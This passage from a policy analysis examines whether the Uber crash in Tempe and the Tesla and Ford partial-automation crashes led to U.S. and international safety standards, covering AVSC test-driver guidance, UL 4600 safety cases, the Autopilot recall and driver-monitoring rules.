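Those comments responded to NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), published on December 3, 2020, almost 33 months after the death. It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which requests views before an agency proposes a rule. NHTSA asked the public 25 questions about how to define, assess and manage the safety of an ADS, and whether to use guidance, regulation or both.

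The evidence that Tempe led to the notice is weak. In its summary, NHTSA describes the framework as drawing on existing federal and outside work, and names no crash as the reason for it. Nine months earlier, in the letter refusing the NTSB's recommendations, the agency had said that it and others were continuing research on possible frameworks. This suggests that work was already under way, although the letter also shows that NHTSA had the Tempe findings by then. The clearest link to the crash is in the NTSB's comments, which urged NHTSA to build the lessons of Tempe into the framework. The comments show what the board wanted, but they do not establish that NHTSA acted on them, as a scope effect would require.

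In January 2025, days before a change of president, NHTSA proposed a voluntary program called the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). Participating companies would give the agency information about their vehicles and operations, and an independent assessment of their safety case and safety management system. NHTSA would review applications and could set conditions. In return, participants could gain a new route to exemptions from federal standards written with human drivers in mind.

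Parts of AV STEP resemble what the NTSB had asked for. NHTSA would evaluate the information companies gave it, as H-19-48 recommended, and would look at safety management systems, which Uber had lacked. But this is weak evidence of a scope effect, because safety management systems were well established in aviation long before the crash. By 2025, safety cases had also been part of UL 4600 for almost five years, and NHTSA had seen many other ADS crashes. AV STEP would also leave the main gap open, because a company with a poor safety program could choose not to take part.

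NHTSA has imposed one binding duty on ADS companies, a 2021 order to report crashes. But as of April 2026, according to the NTSB, there were still no federal requirements for managing safety risk when companies test automated vehicles on public roads.

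## Did the Tempe death start or change industry safety standards?

There were no federal rules on testing, so companies and standards bodies had to write their own guidance. In the three years after the Tempe crash, SAE twice revised its document on road tests, a new industry consortium published advice on test drivers, and Underwriters Laboratories issued UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The crash probably changed what the guidance on test drivers covered, although work on that guidance began years earlier. The crash may also have helped to start UL 4600, but the people who began that project have not publicly said it was their reason.

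### Guidance on test drivers before the crash

SAE issued J3018, its guidance on road-testing prototypes, in March 2015, three years before the Tempe crash, so the crash did not start the writing of safety standards. The original version was written for tests supervised by a person inside the vehicle. According to the NTSB, it gave an intermediate level of guidance on training and overseeing that person. It also covered how to choose test routes, how to move gradually to harder ones, and when the driver or the system should disengage the automation. Uber could have consulted this guidance when it cut its test crews to one person in 2017.

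SAE revised its standards for automated-vehicle test drivers on September 4, 2019. According to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, the revision recommended putting two people in a test vehicle, one to watch the road and one to enter data. It also advised on how long drivers should work between breaks. The article connects these changes to the Uber crash and describes the 2015 version as largely ignoring backup drivers.

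That link is weak evidence, because the journalist made it and the article doesn't attribute it to SAE. Its description of the 2015 version is also hard to reconcile with the NTSB's, and the article mistakenly credits J3018 with defining the levels of automation, which SAE did in J3016. The date also has a routine explanation, since SAE reviews its technical reports at least every five years and J3018 was due for a review by March 2020 regardless of the death.

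### The consortium's advice

Ford, General Motors, Toyota and SAE announced the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) on April 3, 2019. Their press release, *SAE International, Ford, General Motors and Toyota Announce Formation of Consortium* (The Auto Channel, 2019), does not mention Tempe. It presents the consortium as a way to agree on safety principles before companies deploy automated vehicles widely, and to speed up the writing of formal standards. An executive at Ford's automated-vehicle company hoped for standards "that can lead to rule making".

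The founders listed three priorities: data sharing, how automated vehicles interact with other road users, and safe testing. They began with test drivers. The death in Tempe may have made that subject seem urgent, but it was also relatively easy, since developers already had to train test drivers and could compare their methods without revealing how their software worked.

The consortium published its best practice on November 8, 2019. AVSC (2019) recommends choosing drivers with at least three years' experience and no serious moving violations in the past three years. Trainees start in a classroom and on a closed course, where they practice taking over when instructors introduce faults. They must pass written and practical tests before supervising a vehicle on public roads.

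The table compares the advice on oversight with the facts of the Tempe crash. Its last column lists other possible sources of the same idea.

| Situation in Tempe | AVSC's advice | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| One person both watched the road and recorded events | Put at least two people in the vehicle during early-stage testing | Uber's practice until fall 2017; J3018 as revised in September 2019 |
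| The driver was streaming a show on her phone | Ban personal devices for the driver, and for the co-driver while the system is driving | Uber's ban, already in force before the crash |
| Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the video | Monitor drivers with real-time alerts, or periodically review the recorded data | The NTSB's 2017 request that carmakers improve driver monitoring in Level 2 cars |
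| Uber had no fatigue program, though fatigue played no part in the crash | Set maximum hours in writing, with a baseline of a 15-minute break every two hours | Federal limits for pilots, truck drivers and train crews |
| Uber rarely enforced its drug-testing policy, though the NTSB ruled out impairment of the driver as a factor | Test applicants for drugs, then test employees at random or on suspicion | Federal rules for commercial drivers |

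The clause on monitoring is the closest match to the Tempe crash. Under it, a company whose system doesn't alert drivers in real time should periodically review trip data to see whether they are watching the road. Uber had the cameras to do this but seldom used them that way. The ban on devices is much weaker evidence that the crash influenced the standard, because Uber already had such a ban and failed to enforce it.

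AVSC based its recommended hour limits on research into mental fatigue and on federal limits in aviation, trucking and rail. The limits don't match the circumstances of the Tempe crash, because the NTSB found no evidence that the driver was tired, and she had been at the wheel for only about 45 minutes.

The two-person recommendation fits Tempe better, but it applies only to early-stage testing. AVSC defines that stage as demonstrating a prototype in its operating environment, which seems to include Uber's cars on Mill Avenue. A developer that considers its system more mature may use a single driver. Yet AVSC warns that drivers find it harder to stay alert as failures become rarer, so the recommendation for a second person can lapse just as the first becomes more likely to stop paying attention. AVSC relies on monitoring to make up for this, and suggests that monitoring may become more important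 as the technology improves.

The crash could plausibly have influenced the text through Uber. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car. It installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It also required a break after two hours in the driver's seat, the interval AVSC later recommended. Before the crash, Uber had required a break only after four and a half hours of sustained driving.

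Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), joined the consortium on August 13, 2019, according to AVSC's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium Welcomes Uber ATG as First New Member* (2019). That was less than three months before the best practice came out, and every member had to agree to the text. Uber's head of safety, Nat Beuse, said a lot of important work was already underway, so Uber may have arrived too late to change much. Ford, General Motors and Toyota may also have had similar rules for their own drivers.

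The best practice came out eleven days before the NTSB's board met to determine the probable cause of the crash. The investigation could still have influenced the best practice, because NTSB investigators had already discussed with Uber the safety problems they had found, and Uber could pass those lessons to the consortium before the final report came out.

### A text that names no crash

The main text of AVSC's best practice never mentions Uber, Tempe or the NTSB. "Uber ATG" appears only in the acknowledgment, in a list of member companies alongside Daimler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota. The introduction presents the document as a response to NHTSA's guidance and a way to build public trust. The references include SAE documents, California's regulations, and testing guides from Britain, Canada and Singapore, but no accident report.

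Because the AVSC document doesn't mention the Tempe crash, its text can't prove that the crash influenced it. But the omission is only slight evidence that the crash had no influence. Uber was one of the five companies behind the text, and naming the crash would have meant criticizing a member while a federal investigation was still open. The document doesn't name any other crash either, and refers only to the need to avoid "mishaps on public roadways".

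It is still more likely than not that the crash affected what the standards covered. A year and a half after a distracted test driver failed to prevent the death, the industry published detailed advice on keeping test drivers attentive, with Uber as one of its authors. The clause on reviewing recordings closely matches what Uber had failed to do. Drafts from before and after the crash would be much stronger evidence, but AVSC did not exist before the crash, so it has no earlier drafts.

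### From advice to recommended practice

The rationale that SAE International published for upgrading J3018 to a recommended practice in December 2020 cites AVSC's text but no crash.

One passage in the new version tells developers to check that added hardware and software don't interfere with the vehicle's existing systems. This is relevant to Tempe because interference between radars was one reason Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking. But engineers would give the same advice to anyone adding electronics to a finished car, so this passage is less clearly linked to the crash than the one on reviewing video.

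SAE took four and a half years to revise J3018 the first time and only 15 months the second time. The immediate reason for the faster second revision was AVSC, a consortium set up to supply material for formal standards. The crash would have had an adoption effect if it led the founders to create the consortium, but there is little evidence for that beyond the timing.

AVSC's members all committed to supporting the advice in their own safety operations, according to Roads & Bridges' *AV Safety Consortium releases best practices for operator training, oversight* (2019). Outside the consortium, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer and the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, cites the death in a blog post, *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), to show that merely having a safety driver is not enough, and urges every company testing on public roads to follow J3018. But he criticizes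 the document for seeming to assume that a trained driver will be an effective one, and wants companies to measure whether their drivers reduce the risk.

### How UL 4600 works

UL 4600, by contrast, covers how a developer can justify putting a vehicle on the road with nobody supervising it. Underwriters Laboratories, as the standards body was then called, published the first edition on April 1, 2020. The 281-page document requires a developer to write a safety case that meets its requirements, rather than to pass a driving test. In the safety case, the developer makes a claim about safety, breaks it into narrower claims, and supports each with an argument and evidence.

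Perception provides an example. A developer might claim that its vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough for the roads on which it will operate. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the evidence that the voting draft of UL 4600 required for such a claim. The developer had to report at least

- the false negative rate, which measures how often the system misses an object that is there;
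- the false positive rate, which measures how often it detects an object that isn't there.

The developer could add other relevant measurements. It then had to argue that the vehicle's performance was acceptable, because UL 4600 doesn't set a passing score.

Each requirement comes with a list of "prompts", which are points for the developer to consider. Deborah Prince, who manages the standard, explains the four levels of prompts in *UL 4600*, a Center for Auto Safety podcast interview. Developers must always address mandatory prompts. They must also address required prompts unless the vehicle lacks the relevant feature, such as machine learning, in which case they explain why the prompt doesn't apply. The other levels are "highly recommended", which includes many of the examples, and "recommended".

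The standard also lists known pitfalls. Prince recalls a system that scored above 90 percent on test data but missed everyone wearing yellow, the color road workers wear in Pennsylvania. An average can hide such a failure. If two in every 100 pedestrians wear yellow, a system that detects only the other 98 has a false negative rate of just 2 percent, even though it would miss an entire road crew dressed in yellow.

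The two error rates would not have revealed the fault in Uber's software either. The car detected the woman in Tempe, so she was not a false negative in this sense. The software failed because it kept reclassifying her. A convincing safety case would also have needed evidence that the system could classify people correctly and predict where they would go.

An independent assessor audits the finished safety case, mainly to check that it is complete and that each claim can be traced to its evidence. The assessor can be an employee of the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outsider. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the developer doesn't have to publish its safety case. The developer doesn't receive a certificate either, so people outside the company may never learn that it followed the standard.

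### Where UL 4600 came from

Underwriters Laboratories held an event called UL Ventures Day on April 26, 2018, 39 days after the crash. One speaker was Michael Wagner, chief executive of Edge Case Research, an autonomous-systems safety company where Koopman was chief technology officer. After the event, Prince began talking to Wagner about developing a standard, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The article notes that the crash had happened the month before but does not quote either of them as saying that it prompted the conversation.

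The short gap makes it plausible that the crash prompted the work, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If four new projects began each year, a rate invented for illustration, one would begin within 39 days of a crash about a third of the time by chance alone. Only a conversation began on day 39, and Prince dates the start of the work to 2019. Underwriters Laboratories may also have planned the event and invited Wagner before the crash.

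In the podcast, Prince explains the safety-case approach by saying that the technology was changing quickly and companies were using very different designs. A committee trying to prescribe what each vehicle must do might have had no standard after five years. Her explanation doesn't depend on the Tempe crash, and it accounts for the form of UL 4600 but not for why the project began when it did. Underwriters Laboratories (2020), announcing the first edition, describes it as an example of standards keeping pace with new industries and quotes Koopman on its flexibility, but doesn't mention the crash.

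Koopman cites incidents when they are the reason for a proposal. Koopman and Widen (2024) explicitly based its proposed new definitions of safety terms used in UL 4600 and other standards on incidents involving vehicles on public roads. The omission of Tempe from the 2020 announcement is therefore slightly stronger evidence than it would usually be that the crash did not prompt the standard. But Underwriters Laboratories also had a reason not to mention the crash, because Uber had a seat on the panel that approved the standard and the announcement included a statement from the company.

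UL 4600 relies on safety cases, a method that existed before the crash. Slides from the self-driving developer Aurora (Lieu, 2021) trace safety cases to a 1990 report on the fire that destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. The method later spread to rail, medical devices and, in 2011, road vehicles through the standard ISO 26262. The disaster that helped establish it thus happened in another industry, 30 years before Tempe.

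Edge Case Research also had a commercial reason to promote safety cases. In a presentation on UL 4600 to a mine-safety group, the company's Fratrik and Nneji (2020) argued that developers needed products to collect the evidence for safety cases. Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits this situation well because the crash may have made audiences more receptive to people who already had a solution. If so, the crash helped open the project but was not the only cause.

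The content of UL 4600 gives little sign that the Tempe crash shaped its scope. The first edition doesn't cover road testing, which is what Uber was doing when its car killed the woman. While the standard was awaiting approval, the NTSB noted that it focused on finished Level 4 and 5 vehicles and was not expected to give comprehensive guidance on testing. If the crash had determined what went into the standard, it would probably cover test drivers. The crash did show how little a company had to prove before using public roads, and UL 4600 addresses that problem, but only for vehicles that no longer need a test driver.

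There is also no sign that adoption affected when the standard was published. Underwriters Laboratories' *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600, the Standard for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) reports that the organization had a draft by March 28, 2019, and was forming a panel to revise it. The NTSB's report gave the end of 2019 as the expected date of approval. The 31-member panel received hundreds of comments, and the standard came out a few months after the expected date. That was still quick for a document of almost 300 pages. Prince's account suggests this was partly because the panel did not have to agree on how safe a vehicle must be.

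### Uber's part: learning or repairing its reputation?

The crash had a clearer effect on Uber than on UL 4600. Before resuming testing nine months later, the company set up a safety division and moved test-driver training into it. It also changed its software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it, and to brake in an emergency even if it could no longer prevent a collision. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the time of the actual impact and avoided hitting the woman.

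On July 16, 2019, Uber published a "Safety Case Framework" that anyone could copy and adapt. Its central claim was that Uber's vehicles were safe enough for public roads, and it divided that claim into goals for the vehicles and the organization. Slides by Kenner (2019), Uber's director of product safety engineering, show that the company organized its safety case around five principles: a vehicle should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The slides, from a June 2019 workshop, also list UL 4600 and the SAE consortium, AVSC, among Uber's work on standards, several weeks before Uber's membership of AVSC became public.

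Safety engineers disagreed about the framework's value. In a mailing-list post, *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, Martyn (2019) asked why Uber hadn't started with the processes that companies such as Airbus, Siemens and Boeing use, and warned that it would otherwise repeat decades of work and failures. Hunter (2019) pointed out in reply that Uber had published only the upper layers of its argument. Hunter thought the framework lacked supporting strategy and context but welcomed Uber's decision to publish it.

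Uber was open about wanting to repair its reputation. "We have to earn back the trust," Noah Zych, chief of staff of its self-driving unit, said at the framework's launch, as Quartz reported. Having just had a fatal crash, Uber also had good reason to prefer a voluntary standard it could help write to a binding rule written by others. Beuse, who had joined Uber from NHTSA, told Quartz that an industry-wide framework would let companies go on certifying their own vehicles without relying on the government for "a stamp of approval".

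Beuse was among the first people to join the UL 4600 panel. Uber was only one member of the panel, which also included other developers, insurers, academics, government officials and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. But Uber's support was useful to Underwriters Laboratories, which quoted Beuse praising its approach to developing standards when it announced the first edition. In March 2021, Underwriters Laboratories promoted an article about Uber's recovery from the crash under the title *UL 4600 Plays Key Role in Uber's Safety Culture* (2021).

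That title is hard to accept as an account of Uber's first reforms. On the advice of internal and external reviews, Uber had introduced a new safety department, two-person crews and live driver monitoring by December 2018, months before Underwriters Laboratories announced a draft of UL 4600. The standard can't have prompted those changes, though it may have influenced Uber's later work on its safety case.

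Those early changes are the best evidence that Uber was learning as well as managing its image. Putting a second employee in every car and limiting tests to a one-mile loop at 25 mph cost much more than publishing a framework, particularly one that lists goals without evidence that the company has met them. Concern for its reputation may explain why Uber promoted safety cases so publicly, but by then the company had spent a good deal of money on changes that addressed specific failures in Tempe.

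The crash therefore probably contributed to one company's adoption of safety cases, even if it didn't hasten the publication of UL 4600. It is harder to show that the crash influenced other companies. Prince says in the podcast that Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, also published a safety case with the same main elements as UL 4600, though without citing the standard. Waymo, by contrast, did not have a seat on her committee.

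## Did the Tesla Autopilot investigations lead to a standard for monitoring drivers?

The Tesla crashes allow a more direct test than the Uber crash, because the NTSB asked for a specific standard. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE to write performance standards for driver monitoring, the technology that checks whether the driver of a partially automated car is paying attention to the road. It also asked NHTSA to require monitoring that met those standards in all new cars with Level 2 automation. By the spring of 2026 neither had happened, but Tesla had recalled two million cars, and a UN regulation covering driver monitoring was in force in Europe.

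### Two deaths on Autopilot

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, with steering that keeps the car in its lane. In the Williston crash of May 2016, a Model S was traveling at 74 mph on Autopilot when a truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot didn't brake because Tesla had not designed it to recognize crossing traffic, which no Level 2 system of the time could do reliably. The truck driver should have yielded, but an attentive Tesla driver would have had time to act. The Tesla driver didn't react, and had last used the controls almost two minutes earlier, when he raised the cruising speed.

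Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The car checked this by measuring torque, the slight twisting force that a resting hand exerts on the wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder one. After a final message, it slowed to a stop in its lane. Above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes. At lower speeds, it usually didn't appear at all.

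Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the final trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed the first message seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but never sounded the louder one. Touching the wheel restarted the sequence of warnings, so a driver could keep Autopilot running with a few seconds' contact every few minutes. The NTSB concluded that steering torque was a "poor surrogate" for attention, because driving is a visual task and someone can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

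In Mountain View in March 2018, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved area between the highway and an exit ramp, where it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to a driver who relied on it too much and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. It lists Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing cause.

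The car detected this driver's hands on the wheel for roughly two-thirds of the time after he engaged Autopilot, according to *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a critique of the NTSB report by CIEHF, a British professional body for human-factors specialists. The figure in Williston was about 1 percent. This driver still failed to notice that the car was leaving its lane.

CIEHF disputed the NTSB's view that the driver's familiarity with the car played no part. It argued that he may have trusted Autopilot too much because he was used to it. If so, better instructions for new owners would help little, and the car has to keep checking experienced drivers too. CIEHF called for regulation to set minimum requirements for monitoring.

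### What the NTSB asked for

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of Level 2 systems to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged, but it let each manufacturer decide what counted as better. It knew of alternatives to measuring torque on the steering wheel, since Toyota had already put eye-tracking cameras in some Lexus cars and General Motors was using an infrared camera to track the driver's head in Super Cruise.

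The board also asked manufacturers to stop drivers from using these systems on roads they were not designed for. Tesla's manual restricted automated steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the car let the Williston driver use it on roads with ordinary intersections. The board made other requests about data because investigators had needed Tesla's own software to read the car's records.

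The board considered the Mountain View crash at a meeting on February 25, 2020. It issued nine recommendations and warned of insufficient federal oversight of partial automation, according to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020). This time it asked for performance standards, which set a result that every design must achieve but let the manufacturer choose the technology. Such a standard might require a warning within a certain number of seconds after the driver looks away.

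The table shows what had become of the main requests by April 2026.

| Number | Recipient | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37, H-17-39, H-17-40 | Transportation Department and NHTSA | Define what data automated systems must record, and require manufacturers to record and report it | Closed March 2026, unacceptable response; a new request replaced them |
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Find a way to verify that Level 2 systems work only in the conditions they were designed for | Open |
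| H-17-41 | Six manufacturers | Limit Level 2 systems to those conditions | Open, acceptable action |
| H-17-42 | Six manufacturers | Sense drivers' engagement more effectively | Open, acceptable response |
| H-17-43 | Two trade associations | Tell members why those limits matter | Closed September 2024 |
| H-20-2 | NHTSA | Evaluate Autopilot for safety defects and enforce any correction | Open, acceptable response |
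| H-20-3 | NHTSA | Work with SAE on performance standards for driver monitoring | Closed March 2026, acceptable response; H-26-4 replaced it |
| H-20-4 | NHTSA | Require monitoring that meets those standards | Closed March 2026, acceptable response; H-26-4 replaced it |
| H-20-7 | SAE | Work with NHTSA on the same standards | Closed March 2026, unacceptable action, no response received |

The NTSB closed H-20-3 and H-20-4 because it was replacing them with a new recommendation, H-26-4, not because anyone had written the standards. NHTSA still lists both as open.

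### Why NHTSA did not write the standard

NHTSA (2020) replied to the Mountain View recommendations on June 22, 2020. James Owens wrote that two SAE committees were looking at driver monitoring and that NHTSA had a liaison to them. He said the agency would continue its research and then consider possible action. He also wrote that the committees planned to address H-20-4, but he probably meant H-20-3, because H-20-4 asks for a legal requirement, which SAE cannot impose.

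Owens did not say when the committees took up the subject, so it is unclear from the letter whether the crashes prompted their work. The work did not produce what the NTSB wanted. According to the board's 2026 classification, SAE never responded to its request, and the NTSB states in its summary of these investigations that no performance standards exist for driver monitoring systems. SAE had recently adopted J3197, a standard for recording data before a collision, but it doesn't cover Level 2 systems such as Autopilot.

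NHTSA objected to a standard most fully in its answer to H-17-38, which concerned limiting Level 2 systems to suitable roads and conditions. Federal safety standards must by law be objective and practicable, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need a test with a clear result. Level 2 systems differ widely and can change with a software update. Some work only on mapped roads, so an engineer could not switch them on at a test track. Owens thought a standard covering all of them would be "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible."

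That argument is reasonable for limits on where a driver can use the system. It is weaker for driver monitoring, since a tester can look away from the road in any car and time the warning. NHTSA has also recently written a performance standard for a related technology, automatic emergency braking. Congress had ordered that standard, which covers situations that systems on sale a few years earlier could not handle.

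Owens wrote in response to H-20-2 that NHTSA had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted, and he asked the board to close the request. The agency opened such an investigation the following year.

### Why a camera is not enough

Two later crashes showed that a car can have a much better sensor than Tesla's and still monitor its driver badly. Both involved 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road.

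The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two fatal crashes. On February 24, 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford hit a stationary car at almost 75 mph, killing the stationary car's driver. The Ford's driver had been looking repeatedly at the Ford's screen, probably at the navigation. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Ford ran into stopped traffic at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and two people died. Neither Ford driver braked or steered before impact.

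In San Antonio, each brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning, so the driver could look at the screen most of the time as long as he kept glancing up. Similarly, the Williston driver could meet Autopilot's requirement by touching the wheel now and then. In Philadelphia, the system could not distinguish someone watching the road from someone looking at an object held in front of it. The driver could have used her phone in that position without setting off a warning, and the NTSB thought she was probably using it.

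A standard that simply required cameras would not have caught either fault. The NTSB's new recommendation, H-26-4, is accordingly more specific than the ones it replaced. It asks NHTSA to require monitoring that

- warns drivers about short glances away that add up over a longer period;
- distinguishes a real look at the road from a look at a phone in the same direction;
- repeats its warnings, in more than one form, soon enough to keep the time spent looking away to a minimum.

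It also drops the step of working with SAE. The items on glances and phones match the failures in San Antonio and Philadelphia, so these crashes clearly influenced what the investigators asked for. Their influence on any rule depends on NHTSA, which was still researching how to test monitoring systems when the board met on March 31, 2026.

Better monitoring might not have prevented the Philadelphia crash. The driver was impaired by alcohol and traveling 27 mph over the limit, a speed BlueCruise allowed her to set. The San Antonio crash is a stronger argument for a standard, because the NTSB ruled out intoxication of the Ford's driver as a factor.

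### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA had first investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash. It closed that case without seeking a recall, but said this did not rule out a defect. By then, Tesla had updated the software. The September 2016 update shortened most of the intervals for which drivers could keep their hands off the wheel, and disabled automated steering for up to an hour if a driver received three alerts.

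The second investigation began in 2021, and NHTSA expanded it in June 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that in many of the crashes, the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the collision. In the crashes into emergency vehicles for which investigators had video, the driver should have been able to see the vehicle for an average of eight seconds before impact.

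NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes, some of which it knew about through its 2021 order on crash reporting. It set aside 489, mainly because there was too little information, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard;
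- 145 in which the car left the road in slippery conditions;
- 111 in which the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automated steering without meaning to.

The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. It concluded that the system encouraged drivers to trust it too much because it was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, but only weakly checked whether they were paying attention.

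After NHTSA discussed these findings with Tesla, the company filed a recall on December 12, 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars, including every model with Autopilot, and Tesla promised more effective warnings and less confusing controls. By the end of 2025, Tesla had applied the software remedy to 98.8 percent of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

It is less clear whether the remedy worked. NHTSA closed its investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened another the same day to check the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars with the new software and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera in a remedied car, they could not identify any difference in when the warnings began, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall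 fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported. In September 2026 a Democratic member of the House urged NHTSA to act on misuse of Autopilot and of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

The recall is the clearest case in the Tesla record of crashes leading to a change that a regulator could enforce, because NHTSA based its account of the recall on an analysis of crashes. However, NHTSA already knew about the Williston and Mountain View crashes when it turned down the NTSB's request in June 2020, and it acted only when it had more crashes to examine.

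### Industry principles after a crash in Texas

In April 2021 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main trade group for carmakers in the United States, published principles for Level 2 systems. It called for driver monitoring as standard equipment, escalating warnings, and a car that slows or stops if the driver doesn't respond, but it asked carmakers only to consider installing a camera. The day before, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would have directed the Transportation Department to set performance standards for monitoring and require it on all new passenger vehicles.

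Both announcements came within ten days of a crash near Houston in which a Tesla left a winding road and hit a tree, killing two men. A local constable said he was almost certain that nobody was in the driver's seat. Consumer Reports' *Auto Industry and Lawmakers Call for Driver Monitoring Systems to Improve Safety* links the proposals to this crash and describes the magazine's test, which confirmed that Autopilot could operate with the driver's seat empty.

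The first account of the crash was wrong. Tesla soon reported that the steering wheel was deformed, which suggested someone had been sitting behind it. In 2023 the NTSB attributed the crash to excessive speed by a driver impaired by alcohol and sedating antihistamines, and did not name Autopilot as a cause. So if this crash prompted the principles, it did so because of a mistaken belief about what had happened.

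It probably affected their timing more than their content. A trade group is unlikely to get its members to agree on principles in ten days, and the NTSB had been asking for better monitoring since 2017. The Senate bill also gave carmakers a reason to show they could deal with the problem voluntarily.

### Safety ratings

In the spring of 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, introduced ratings for the safeguards on partial automation. David Kidd, a senior researcher there, explained the motive in *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do* (2024), writing that the institute has become a "de facto regulator" because NHTSA has failed to act.

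The Tesla crashes contributed to that decision at most indirectly. Kidd cites the NTSB's Autopilot investigations to support a position IIHS already held. In 2016, the institute had warned NHTSA that drivers would confuse partial automation with something more capable and rely on it too much. The warning came a few months after the Williston crash, which may have influenced it, but before any of the NTSB's recommendations on the subject.

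### UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171, which took effect on September 22, 2024, comes closest to what the NTSB requested. It covers systems that assist with both steering and speed. To get a car approved under it, a manufacturer has to show that the car monitors the driver's engagement, gives distinct warnings and stops if the driver fails to respond.

In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2024), Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, compared a late draft with the rules in UN Regulation 79 that it would eventually replace. The table shows these figures beside the intervals Tesla used in 2016.

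| System or rule | First warning with hands off the wheel | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot in the Williston car, above 45 mph | 1 to 5 minutes | Two chimes and a final message, then the car stops in its lane |
| Autopilot after September 2016, above 45 mph on suitable roads | 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle | Three alerts disable automated steering for an hour or until the driver restarts the car |
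| UN Regulation 79 | 15 seconds | Red warning and sound by 30 seconds; system switches off after another 30 |
| UN Regulation 171, January 2024 draft | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver's eyes are on the road | Sound after another 10 seconds |

The draft also required a warning when the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds, which the older rules did not. Mütze welcomed this but wanted a limit of two seconds, because research has found that longer glances at least double the risk of a crash or near-crash. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 167 meters in five seconds.

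There is little evidence that the Tesla crashes led to the regulation. The introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) attributes it to the growing variety of systems on the market and a gap in existing rules, and doesn't mention any crashes. UN delegates had also adopted the 15-second limit before the NTSB finished its Williston report, which mentions the limit. Crashes may have contributed indirectly. The Dutch Safety Board investigated several for a 2019 report, in which it criticized the weak monitoring provisions in Regulation 79, and Mütze draws on that report to explain why Europe needed new rules.

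The regulation also suggests why the United Nations could write a rule that NHTSA found so difficult to write. Type approval lets government authorities audit a manufacturer's design documents and judge whether the system will "aim to" achieve a result. An American standard can't easily use such language, because manufacturers there certify their own cars and have to know whether they have passed.

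### Recalls in place of a standard

In its 2020 letter, NHTSA presented its authority over defects as the tool it could use when a system proved unsafe. There is a good case for this approach, because a recall can fix cars already on the road, whereas a new federal standard would normally apply only to cars built after it took effect. Using its defect authority also lets the agency judge a system as a whole. NHTSA objected that Autopilot's monitoring was too weak for a system that did so much, but the same monitoring might be adequate in a car that did less. A single standard could be too lax for some systems and needlessly strict for others.

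A standard written too early can also lock in the wrong measure. Regulation 79 required carmakers to check that drivers had their hands on the wheel, but in some cars a driver could fool the check by hanging a weight on the rim. Europe had no rule on checking where drivers of these cars were looking until 2024.

A recall's main weakness is that it binds only one company. According to Consumer Reports, most other carmakers with systems like Autopilot also relied on steering torque to monitor drivers in 2021, and Tesla's recall did not require them to change. Ford cars crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia less than three months after Tesla filed the recall.

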